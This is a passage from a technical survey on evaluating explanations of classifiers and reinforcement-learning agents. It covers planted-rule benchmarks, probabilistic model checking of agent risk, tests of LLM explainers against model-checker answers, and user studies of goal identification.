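Researchers can check whether a model follows a planted rule before they grade the explanation. *AIDE* (2024), which explains a prediction by pointing to training examples, planted rules such as "all French messages are spam" and first measured whether the classifier followed them on new messages. This rules out a model that never learned the rule, but not one that learned a substitute, such as looking for accented letters, unless the rule and the substitute give different answers on some of the test messages.

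### Rules written by hand

Zhang and colleagues removed the doubt by setting the weights of their main test networks themselves. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its task is to name the most common colour among the objects in a picture. It contains a small detector for each colour, which computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\bigl(0,\ I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\bigr),$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the red, green and blue values of a pixel, and each $I$ is 1 if the value matches the target colour exactly and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the colours then compete for a share of the probability. Each red pixel therefore raises the probability of "red", and each green pixel lowers it.

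Because Zhang and colleagues knew the right answer, they could see how much a method's settings matter. Integrated gradients, which needs a baseline picture, failed the test with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a grey that is almost black. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the picture into segments. Nobody knows the right baseline or segments for a real photograph, so a method that passes with ideal settings may do worse there.

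Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to test some proxy scores. They ranked the explanation methods by how well they matched the known answer and by each proxy score, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement was 0.42 for insertion scores and 0.61 for deletion scores. It fell to 0.02 and 0.47 respectively when they made the network respond erratically to colours it wasn't designed to handle, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs.

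A simpler approach is to test explanation methods on a model whose rule people can already read, such as a weighted sum. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) notes that any error then comes from the explanation. However, explanation methods were developed for models that people can't read, and researchers have to define the correct answer separately for each type of readable model. Even for a weighted sum, they must choose whether the slope or the SHAP score is the correct answer, because the two can have opposite signs, as they did for the random walker.

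Another option is to train an opaque model to follow a known rule. *Pando* (2026) generates a small decision tree and trains a language model to follow it. In the version that *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses, the model reads a description of a car, such as a black 2020 BMW with 300 horsepower and a leather interior, and answers yes or no to buying it. The tree has one to four levels of tests. If it recommends every car with more than 250 horsepower, the correct explanation for this BMW names only horsepower. The explanation also has a direction, because lowering the horsepower to 250 or less would change the answer to no.

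### Birds with removable parts

A researcher can also leave the model's rule unknown and measure how the model responds to clean changes in its input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a data set of cartoon birds, for this purpose. Each bird has a beak (4 versions), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and a tail (9). These parts give 2,592 combinations, of which 50 serve as species. Because a program draws the birds, it can also draw the same bird without its beak, with the background showing where the beak was.

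A bird without a beak would normally be an out-of-distribution input, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divided the probability equally among them. The network therefore learned to handle missing parts, unlike the Atari agents in tests with blacked-out screens.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, whose 2026 framework judges explanations against the model and not the data, extended this design to other kinds of input. The true importance of part $j$ is

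$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus j),$$

where $f$ is the model's output for the class in question and $x \setminus j$ is the input without part $j$. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the definition to three types of data:

- **Silhouettes.** They turned the birds into black-and-white shapes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour, which left 47. Removing a part sets its pixels to the background value.
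- **Time series.** They traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from each point to a fixed centre, which gave a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again.
- **Tables.** They used three features, each with a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 when $0.5\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6. A number can't be absent in the way a beak can, so "removing" a feature here means lowering it by one step.

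On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these differences don't matter, because $g_j$ describes what the model does even when the model is wrong. Their argument holds if the goal is to explain the model rather than the birds themselves.

They compared nine explanation methods with these measured answers. The main score, similarity, is $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$, where $e_j$ is the importance the explanation gives to part $j$ and $g_j$ is the measured importance of that part. If the $e_j$ values and the $g_j$ values each add up to 1, a perfect match scores 1. A dash means they didn't test the method on that type of data.

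| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. LORE derives rules from artificial neighbours of the input.

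On silhouettes, no method came close to the measured answer. The scores for integrated gradients averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43. That is close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so most pictures must have scored near 0 or near 1. LIME had the lowest similarity score but the highest score, 0.932, for separating important places from random ones. The gradient scored 0.5 on that measure, no better than chance. LIME's segments help it leave out the background, but it still divides the credit wrongly among the parts of the bird.

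KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on time series is probably weak evidence about Shapley values. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had it treat every point of the sequence as a separate feature, which they suggest made it miss the links between neighbouring points. T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for longer stretches, did far better.

### Why the gradient scored 0.98

The definition of importance almost guarantees the gradient's high score for tables. The test measures a feature's importance by lowering the feature by 0.01 and recording the change in the output. This is a standard way to estimate a gradient, so the test compares the gradient with a close estimate of it.

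An example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that a model outputs the weighted sum from the table task, and that the features are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum is 0.61, just above the threshold. The features' shares of importance are then:

| Measure of importance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Similarity to the one-step measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of lowering the feature by one step | 19% | 54% | 27% | 1 |
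| Gradient | 18% | 55% | 27% | 0.99 |
| Effect of lowering the feature to zero | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.38 |

Feature 1 supplies most of the sum, but its curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change in it has little effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero would give the last row, because the three features act separately in this formula. They would score 0.38, even though they correctly measure the effect of setting each feature to zero. If Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had defined importance as that effect, the gradient would have scored 0.37 in this example.

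RISE may have come first on time series for a similar reason, since it hides random stretches of the sequence and records the output, much as $g_j$ removes a part. But this resemblance isn't always enough, because RISE and LIME also hide parts of silhouettes and did poorly there.

The choice to remove one part at a time also affects the measured importances. If a bird's wings and its tail are each enough to identify it, removing either may change nothing, in which case both get an importance of zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-removal test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. Another of their tests lists every set of parts sufficient to identify the species and measures how much of the best-matching set the explanation covers.

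### Does the scoring test direction?

$g_j$ is signed, so the tail's importance is negative if removing the tail makes the network more confident. The scoring discards most of this information. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient before comparing it with the answer, and took absolute values of all the maps in their time series illustration. Their similarity score and their other distance measure compare shares of a total, which can't be negative. If the true effects of two parts are +0.6 and −0.4, an explanation of −0.6 and +0.4 has every sign wrong but gets a perfect score once the signs are removed.

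Even with the signs restored, the table task would still have been a poor test of direction. All three weights are positive, and each sine curve rises from 0 to 1, so raising any feature raises the weighted sum. A method that gave every feature a plus sign would get every direction in the designed rule right without using the model.

Hesse and colleagues keep the sign of the output change but compare only rankings. If removing three parts lowers the output by 5, 3 and 1, an explanation that scores them −1, −3 and −5 gets a perfect score because the order is right, although it implies that all three parts are evidence against the species. Across 24 combinations of method and network, they found that correctness was a weakness of all the methods they examined, even by this lenient standard.

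Testing signs separately can change whether a method passes. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, on their colour-counting network. It passed when they ignored signs but failed when they graded the positive and negative pixels separately, and it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colours. They conclude that DeepSHAP can find relevant features but can't reliably determine whether those features raise or lower the output. This test provides better evidence about claims of direction than any of the similarity scores.

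### What sequential decisions require

A classifier has only its input, but an agent also acts in a world, so the researcher has to decide whether to remove a part from the world or only from what the agent observes. Suppose a car is about to brake for a fallen branch. If the researcher removes the branch only from the camera image, the car drives on and its risk rises. If the researcher removes it from the road as well, the car still drives on, but its risk falls.

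The equivalent of $g_j$ for risk is

$$g_j^{\text{risk}} = \rho_H^\pi(s) - \rho_H^\pi(s \setminus j),$$

where $\rho_H^\pi$ is the risk under policy $\pi$ within time horizon $H$. It is positive if the presence of part $j$ makes failure more likely. The researcher also has to decide how long the change lasts, since a branch that vanishes for a single frame may make no difference. The agent has to have met worlds without branches in training, as the bird classifier met birds without beaks. And unless the environment is small enough for exact calculation, each risk is an estimate. To distinguish risks of 5% and 7%, a situation with five removable parts would need six sets of 2,210 runs, or about 13,000 episodes.

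A known best policy removes some of these difficulties. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate tasks in which the state and the action are both lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The next state is

$$s_{t+1} = \psi(s_t + a_t W + b).$$

The fixed random weights $W$ make the action depend on the features of the state, and $b$ shifts the result. $\psi$ then maps the total into the permitted range. As its input goes from 0 to 1, its output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and this pattern repeats.

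Pleiss and colleagues first define the best policy as a network with random weights, then reward the agent for imitating it. If $e$ is the average error across the parts of the action, the agent's reward for a step is $1 - 4e$, or zero if that is negative. An error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.6. An error of 0.25, roughly what an agent would get by always choosing the middle of the range, gives zero. Because the best action is known in every state, the agent's error can be calculated exactly.

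Three standard training algorithms learned these tasks with varying success. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the number of state and action dimensions grew. Across all the experiments, agents performed 1.38% worse on average just outside the range of states they had trained on, and 5.10% worse in the most distant region tested. So even in these tasks, knowing the best policy is not enough to determine which policy an agent has learned.

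Pleiss and colleagues study learning rather than explanations, but a researcher could use the best policy as the agent and test explanations of it. In its simplest form, part $j$ of the best action is $\Phi\bigl(\sum_i w_{ji}s_i + c_j\bigr)$, where the $w_{ji}$ are known weights, $c_j$ is a constant and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that always rises. In every state, raising feature $s_i$ therefore raises that part of the action if $w_{ji}$ is positive and lowers it if $w_{ji}$ is negative. These known signs would allow a proper test of whether an explanation gives the right direction for each feature's effect on the agent's behaviour.

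This test case would not test claims about risk. The best policy earns the full reward from every state, so no state is more dangerous than another. Even if runs are set to end when the reward for a step falls too low, this never happens under the best policy, so its risk is zero everywhere and does not increase in any direction. A trained agent does have a risk, but it depends on where the agent makes mistakes, and nobody designed those. Effects over many steps would also be hard to test because $\psi$ doubles small differences at each step. If two runs start 0.001 apart in one feature and take the same actions, the gap typically grows to half the range in about nine steps.

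### Agents with planted cues and faults

In early work on Atari agents, Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The pixels encoded the action a strong agent would take, and the researchers trained new agents to predict that action. Control agents saw random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a strong cue in a known place, but not that they can divide credit correctly among several weaker causes or find the direction of an effect.

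*ASQ-IT* (2023), which presents a tool for querying an agent's behaviour, planted a known fault in driving agents by building each one from two trained agents. The first drives until a trigger event, such as being in lane 2 below another car, and then the second takes over. The researchers know exactly when the behaviour changes and what triggers the change, but not why either agent drives as it does. Thirteen people took part in the study, eight of them using the tool, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the tool helps.

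*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier studies of this kind. In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio built Frogger agents with controlled deficits and asked people to identify each agent's abilities and limits from visual summaries. In 2021, Olson and colleagues hid the position of the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% with the help of counterfactual images. None of these studies compared several explanation methods on the same set of planted faults.

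Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would do so. They have published its design but no results. A language model that writes code receives a faulty agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. Its score is

$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to the range 0 to 1, where the three values of $P$ are the performance of the repaired, faulty and fault-free agents. If the faulty agent earns 40, the fault-free one 80 and the repaired one 70, the score is 0.75. The same language model also attempts the repair without any explanation. If it then reaches 60, for a score of 0.5, the method gets credit only for the extra 0.25. In another control, the language model receives a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

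The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, a data-centre cooling agent trained in summer and used in winter, and an agent in a small treasure-hunting grid whose discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. The last example shows why knowing the fault doesn't always give a correct local explanation. Suppose the agent can collect either a treasure worth 1 that is one move away or a treasure worth 10 that is three moves away, but not both. With the faulty discount factor, the large treasure has a discounted value of $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$, so the agent takes the small one, and the fault explains why. If the large treasure is only two moves away, its discounted value is 3, and the agent goes for it just as a fault-free agent would, so the fault made no difference to that decision.

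The repair score also measures how useful an explanation is, not whether it is true. A vague explanation might lead the language model to the right file by chance, while a correct one might describe a symptom that doesn't help. Rachum and colleagues expect some methods to do worse than no explanation, because a true but irrelevant symptom can mislead. They also concede that faults designed by hand may differ from faults in deployed systems, such as errors in the data supply.

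### What a pass or a failure implies elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models if its explanations reach a stated standard for every model in the class. Testing can refute that claim with a single failure but cannot prove it, however many tests the method passes. *Pando* makes the more practical argument that methods which struggle with small planted rules are unlikely to cope with harder problems. Rachum and colleagues report that most of the methods it tested that use a model's internal workings did no better than questioning the model.

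Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being reliable on the real problem. Reliable methods pass the easy test 95% of the time, and unreliable ones pass it 60% of the time, because the test doesn't contain whatever makes them fail on the real problem. A failure then lowers the chance that the method is reliable to 11%, but a pass raises it only to 61%. If the test does contain the cause of the errors, and only 10% of unreliable methods pass as a result, a pass raises the chance to 90%.

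A failure counts this strongly only if the test was fair. The test must grade the method on the question it is designed to answer, which the table task did not do for integrated gradients. The method also needs sensible settings, and the test case mustn't contain an artificial difficulty that real models lack. For example, a hand-built detector that responds to one exact colour has a gradient of zero for almost every other colour, whereas a trained network may respond more gradually. Zhang and colleagues accept that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones.

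For a pass to mean much, the test case has to share the features of the real problem that cause errors. The most important are:

- **Correlated features.** Real measurements often rise and fall together, so a method can credit one that has no effect.
- **Features that act together.** Two causes may matter only in combination, or either may be enough without the other.
- **Effects that change direction.** A change may be safe up to a point and dangerous beyond it.
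- **Unfamiliar inputs.** The model may respond erratically to the altered inputs that the method uses.
- **Learned rules.** A trained agent may rely on a shortcut, or on many weak cues at once.
- **Delay and feedback.** Failure may come many steps later, after the agent has responded to the change.
- **Chance and rarity.** The method may have seen only a few failures, some of them due to luck.
- **Missing causes.** The data may omit something that affects both the agent's actions and the outcome.

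A known-answer test of Davoodi and Komeili's direction of risk could include most of these. It might use a small world with danger on both sides of the agent, a wall in front of one of the dangers, and a second coordinate that nearly always equals the first but has no effect. The log should contain few failures, and the researcher should test both a skilled policy and a clumsy one, because the method gives both policies the same direction. If the method got the sign wrong in this test, nobody should trust its directions for the walking robot. If it got the signs right, the result would give some support for using it on the robot, but much less for using it on the intensive-care records, where doctors chose treatments partly for reasons the records may not contain.

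## Can the true risk be computed exactly?

If someone can write down every rule of an environment, probabilistic model checking can calculate the chance of a stated event directly from those rules, without running episodes to estimate it. Gross, Betten and Spieker used it to find policies with identical behaviour, but it can also show whether risk rises or falls as claimed.

### A risk for every state

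A model checker needs a formal model, which is a complete MDP of the environment, and a property, which is a precise statement of the event. For example, the property for "the run eventually reaches an unsafe state" is usually written $P_{=?}[F\ \text{unsafe}]$. $F$ stands for "eventually", and $F^{\le 200}$ limits the event to the next 200 steps.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a children's board game. The players roll a die to pick fruit from four trees, and they lose if a raven reaches the orchard before they have picked it all. A short program lists the roughly 22,500 positions that can be reached from the start. The model checker Storm then computes, in 0.015 seconds, that perfect play wins with probability 0.631.

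A common way to compute this number is to solve the recursion for risk iteratively. The checker starts with 1 in every unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. It then replaces each state's number with the average of the numbers for the states that may come next, and repeats this until the numbers settle. This gives the risk for every state, not just the starting one.

"Exact" here means exact up to a numerical tolerance, which is $10^{-6}$ by default in Storm. At that setting, three algorithms gave answers for the board game that agreed to within a millionth. When Volk and colleagues loosened the tolerance to 0.1, the answer fell to 0.58.

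### The lowest possible risk and the agent's own

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a treatment model small enough to solve by hand. A patient in state 0 can receive treatment A or treatment B. Treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. State 1 has only one treatment, after which the patient survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2.

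The risk in state 1 is therefore 0.2. In state 0 it is $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ with treatment A, and $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ with treatment B. The lowest risk any policy could achieve from state 0 is 0.14, but an agent that always chooses B has a risk of 0.68.

| Policy | Risk in state 0 | Risk in state 1 | Change from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| Agent that chooses B | 0.68 | 0.20 | −0.48 |

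An explanation might claim that moving this patient from state 0 to state 1 would be dangerous. The claim is true if the risk is calculated under the best possible treatment, but false if it is calculated under this agent's treatment. Both answers are exact, so anyone who grades the claim has to specify which risk it refers to.

To find the lowest possible risk, the checker uses the best action in each state instead of the agent's action:

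$$\rho_{\min}(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho_{\min}(s').$$

This covers every policy without listing them. No policy can avoid failure from a state where $\rho_{\min}$ is 1, so such a state is supercritical in Davoodi and Komeili's sense. They could only approximate this property from their log.

To compute the agent's own risk, the checker fixes the policy, so each state has either one action or fixed probabilities over several. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. Solving the chain gives the risk in every state. The label for a claim about feature $i$ is the sign of $\Delta_i(s)$, the risk in the changed state minus the risk in the present one. A single computation therefore labels every pair of neighbouring states without running any episodes, however rare the failures, provided that both states exist in the model and their risks differ by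 more than the numerical error.

### Trained agents and their avoidable risk

The tool COOL-MC does this for neural networks. It gives the network a state, records the action, adds every state that could follow, and continues until no new states appear. It then passes the resulting chain to Storm.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to an agent that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and the agent divides a budget that refills every four years. Under the trained policy, the probability that a bridge fails is 3.55%. The lowest possible probability is zero, so all of this risk comes from the agent's choices. The lowest possible risk would be useless for grading directions here because it is zero in every state that a perfect policy can reach. Moving between two of those states never changes it, although the agent's own risk may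 change a great deal.

Gross also used the exact risk to test explanations of the agent. One hypothesis was that the agent neglects maintenance near the end of the 20 years, because failures after that don't affect its reward. Gross altered the agent's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, while the bridges aged as before. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the result has no sampling error and the altered year kept its correct place in the budget cycle, which made the input more plausible. Measuring how much the agent spent under each input would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

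Another result shows why importance and risk need separate checks. By average gradient, the condition of bridge 1 affected the agent's output more than the condition of either other bridge. Gross then replaced the agent's reading of that condition with one of three coarse levels, and the failure probability changed only from 3.547% to 3.542%. The finer detail therefore made almost no difference to safety, though the agent may still need to distinguish good condition from poor.

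Gross calls the attention to bridge 1 a bias because bridge 1's condition ranked above bridge 2's even when bridge 2 was the one in poor condition. But the three bridges differ by design, so unequal attention isn't necessarily a fault. Researchers could use the same chain to help settle this by comparing the agent's risk when bridge 2 is in poor condition with the lowest possible risk from the same states.

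### A model checker as an oracle for language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to explain agents. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, test whether these models can correctly state the facts an explanation would be based on. The language model receives a written description of an environment, a state and a question, and must answer in a fixed format that a program can grade. A model checker provides the correct answers.

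There are ten kinds of question:

- **One state.** How likely is success from here, and must every successful run pass through this state (a bottleneck)?
- **Actions.** Which action is best, which is worst, and how do they all rank?
- **A group of states.** Does it contain a bottleneck, or a dead end from which success is impossible?
- **Two states.** Which is more promising, which is safer, and which is the bottleneck?

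The safer state is the one with the lower $\rho_{\min}$, so this question is the closest to a claim about the direction of risk.

Gross and Spieker used seven environments: a slippery grid with holes (Frozen Lake), the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, a water-measuring puzzle, and tasks in delivery, share trading, job scheduling and dam control. Only the first two have bottlenecks, so they asked the bottleneck questions only for those. For each category, they used up to 20 states, chosen to be difficult. For the safer-state question, they preferred pairs with nearly equal risks. They collected one answer per question from each model, at a setting that makes its output almost deterministic.

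Averaged over the environments, Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43. Random answers scored 0.51. When Gross and Spieker chose the states at random instead, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55, about the same as random answers at 0.54.

These scores must include some credit for close answers, so they are not exactly the share of correct answers. Gross and Spieker write that a stated probability counts as correct only if it equals the checker's result. A random number would almost never match it, yet random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on this question.

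The safer-state results are much weaker than the averages suggest:

| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| River crossing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Water measuring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Delivery | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Share trading | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Job scheduling | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
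| Dam control | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

In four environments every score is 0 or 1, even for random answers. Random guessing on 20 separate pairs would get all of them right about once in a million attempts, so each of these rows was almost certainly computed from a single pair of states. The Frozen Lake scores are consistent with six pairs. Only the job scheduling and dam control scores are consistent with the full 20.

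Across those two environments, Qwen3.5 was right in 23 of 40 cases. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. The pairs were hard, but Qwen3.5 also got 23 of 40 right when Gross and Spieker chose the pairs at random. So although it scored 0.85 overall, Qwen3.5 showed no clear ability there to tell which of two states is safer.

The rows with few cases also affect the overall averages, because a cell with one pair counts as much as a cell with 20 cases. The question about the more promising state also has few cases in the same four environments. Without these eight cells, the averages are about 0.83, 0.72 and 0.50, compared with 0.47 for random answers. The two larger models are still clearly better than guessing, but the smallest one no longer scores below guessing.

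Some of the models' success may also come from recall. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on water measuring, both classic puzzles with published solutions, but only 0.59 on job scheduling. Gross and Spieker want the scores to indicate how far to trust the same models where no oracle exists, and scores on familiar puzzles are weaker evidence for that.

### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

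Gross and Spieker describe passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations. If a language model wrongly believes that moving right is safe, it can't correctly explain that the agent avoided moving right because of a hole. The condition applies only to explanations that mention consequences. An explanation such as "This agent goes north whatever it observes" can be true even if the speaker doesn't know whether north is a good choice.

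A language model can pass and still explain an agent's action wrongly, because the questions are about optimal behaviour, not any particular agent. Suppose an agent on the slippery grid moves right in every state, and in one state right is the best action because a hole lies below. The model could answer all ten kinds of question perfectly and still say that the agent moved right to avoid the hole. That explanation would describe the environment correctly but give the wrong reason for the move, because the agent would have moved right even without the hole.

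The same gap can also change which state is safer. In the treatment example, the correct answer to the safer-state question is state 0, because its lowest risk is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for state 1. But for the agent that chooses treatment B, state 1 is safer. A language model that passed the test and then applied its answer to this agent would choose the wrong state.

Gross and Spieker note that the same scheme would work for questions about a fixed policy, since the checker can also analyse the policy's chain. That would provide correct answers for checking claims about an agent's risk. It still wouldn't reveal the agent's reasons, because two policies that use different features can produce the same chain.

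### Exact answers about an estimated model

The probabilities in the board game come from a fair die, but in medicine somebody has to estimate them. The sepsis study by Gross uses *ICU-Sepsis*, a model that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from the records of about 17,000 patients. It groups patients' conditions into 716 states and has 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of fluid with five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

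Storm computed that the probability of survival in this model ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.8751 under the best. Gross's trained agent also reached 0.8751, so none of its 12.5% risk of death was avoidable within the model. This is unsurprising because the agent first learned to copy Storm's best policy, and during later practice a filter replaced every inferior action with an optimal one.

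COOL-MC also indicated that the agent relied heavily on one feature, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Shuffling this feature changed the agent's choices more than shuffling any other in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the agent may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Unlike the exact survival figure, this interpretation is uncertain, because each of the 716 states has its own fixed list of feature values and the network could be using the previous dose mainly to recognise which state it is in. To test this, Gross could raise the previous dose in the agent's input and check whether the new dose also rises.

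The probabilities come from counting. If doctors gave a treatment 50 times in some state and the patient moved to a certain other state 10 times, the model sets that probability to 0.2. For treatments that doctors gave no more than 20 times in a state, Choudhary and colleagues substitute the average result of the more common ones. The bounds of 0.633 and 0.8751 therefore cover only treatments that doctors often chose. This is one reason even random treatment achieves 0.78 in the model, the same as the doctors' estimated policy.

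When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 20 to 5, the best possible survival rate rose from 0.88 to 0.96, although only 77% of the patients in the records survived. They suspect that the best policy relied on rare treatments that had gone well by chance. A search for the best policy tends to pick out such lucky estimates. The lowest possible risk of death is 12% in the model with a cut-off of 20 and 4% in the model with a cut-off of 5, and each figure is correct for its own model.

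A label for the direction of risk comes from comparing two such figures, so it is subject to the errors in both. If a treatment was followed by a bad outcome on 2 of 21 occasions, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 1% to 30%. Each state is also the average of a cluster of patients, and two clusters will usually differ in many of the 47 features. The model may contain no state that represents the same patient with only a higher heart rate, so the checker may have nothing to compare. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

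The calculation can include uncertainty in the probabilities. Volk and colleagues replaced the die's probability of 1/6 for each face with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best chance of winning then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, depending on whether the die favoured the raven or the players. Comparing separate ranges for two states can be misleading when checking a direction claim. For example, moving the raven one step closer never helps the players, whatever the die's probabilities, yet the ranges for the two positions may overlap. The risks of both states have to be computed with the same version of the model, and the label is safe if their difference has the same sign in every version.

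### How far the method reaches

The number of states grows very quickly. The three-bridge model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, and each further bridge multiplies the combinations of conditions by ten. If the walking robot's 24 features had only ten levels each, there would be $10^{24}$ combinations. Other techniques help at moderate sizes. In the board game, for example, merging positions that behave identically removed 95% of the states.

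Following a single policy can also greatly reduce the number of states to check. The bridge agent's chain for the failure question had 27,856 states, and Gross built and solved it in 51 seconds. In a companion paper of the same name, *COOL-MC* (2026), Gross checked an agent that orders platelets for a blood bank and found a 2.9% risk of running out within 200 steps. That agent's chain had 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. But the chain isn't always smaller than the full model, since the sepsis agent could reach every state in its model. A test of direction also often needs a neighbouring state that the agent would never visit, so the checker has to extend the chain from there.

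COOL-MC also requires a finite set of actions and a policy that depends only on the current state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the approach to agents that choose among actions at random, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends it to language models that act as the agent.

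If the agent can't observe the whole state, the lowest possible risk may be an unfair standard. Volk and colleagues changed the board game so that someone secretly removes fruit before it starts. Players who could see everything would win with probability 0.666, but players who couldn't see the trees could reach at most 0.660. Finding the best policy for such players is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case, but Storm can often give upper and lower bounds.

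For larger environments, Gross proposes building a small discrete model that captures the essential structure and using it to look for faults in a policy trained elsewhere. This could reveal a habit such as neglecting maintenance near the deadline, because the habit belongs to the policy. A direction of risk also depends on the environment, so the small model can get it wrong. If the model merges a robot leaning slightly forward with one leaning slightly back, the checker will compute the same risk for both, a result that is exact for the small model but may be false in the original environment.

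## Is an explanation correct if it helps someone predict the agent?

People often want an explanation because they have to act on it, for example by deciding when to take over from a self-driving car. Some researchers therefore grade an explanation by how well readers can use it to predict what the agent will do or what it is trying to achieve. The researchers don't need to know the agent's mechanism, and each prediction is clearly right or wrong. But the result also depends on the reader, who can predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

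### Ratings and predictions

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that asking people whether an explanation seems clear or satisfying reveals their opinions, not whether the explanation works. They recommend measuring what people do, which takes more work than collecting ratings. If the explanation is meant to help people find faults in an agent, researchers could ask them to predict its next action, next sub-goal or overall goal, or to identify a change that would make it act differently. When people and agents work together, researchers could measure how well they complete the task or how often they get in each other's way.

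These tests also have weaknesses, which Gyevnar and Towers list. The next action may be easy to guess. An explanation may give away the answer, as when a counterfactual explanation names the change that people have to find. A team may complete its task without using the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers still include ratings in their scheme, as a record of what people prefer.

### Guessing the goal of a Ms Pac-Man agent

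In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to identify the goals of agents playing Ms Pac-Man. They trained four agents, each with a different reward. The first earned a point for every dot it ate, and the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. Participants saw a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose that agent's goal from the four.

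The study compared four kinds of explanation:

- **Similar example:** a video of the agent playing on from a similar position in its training.
- **Reward forecast:** a text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence describing what the agent will do next.
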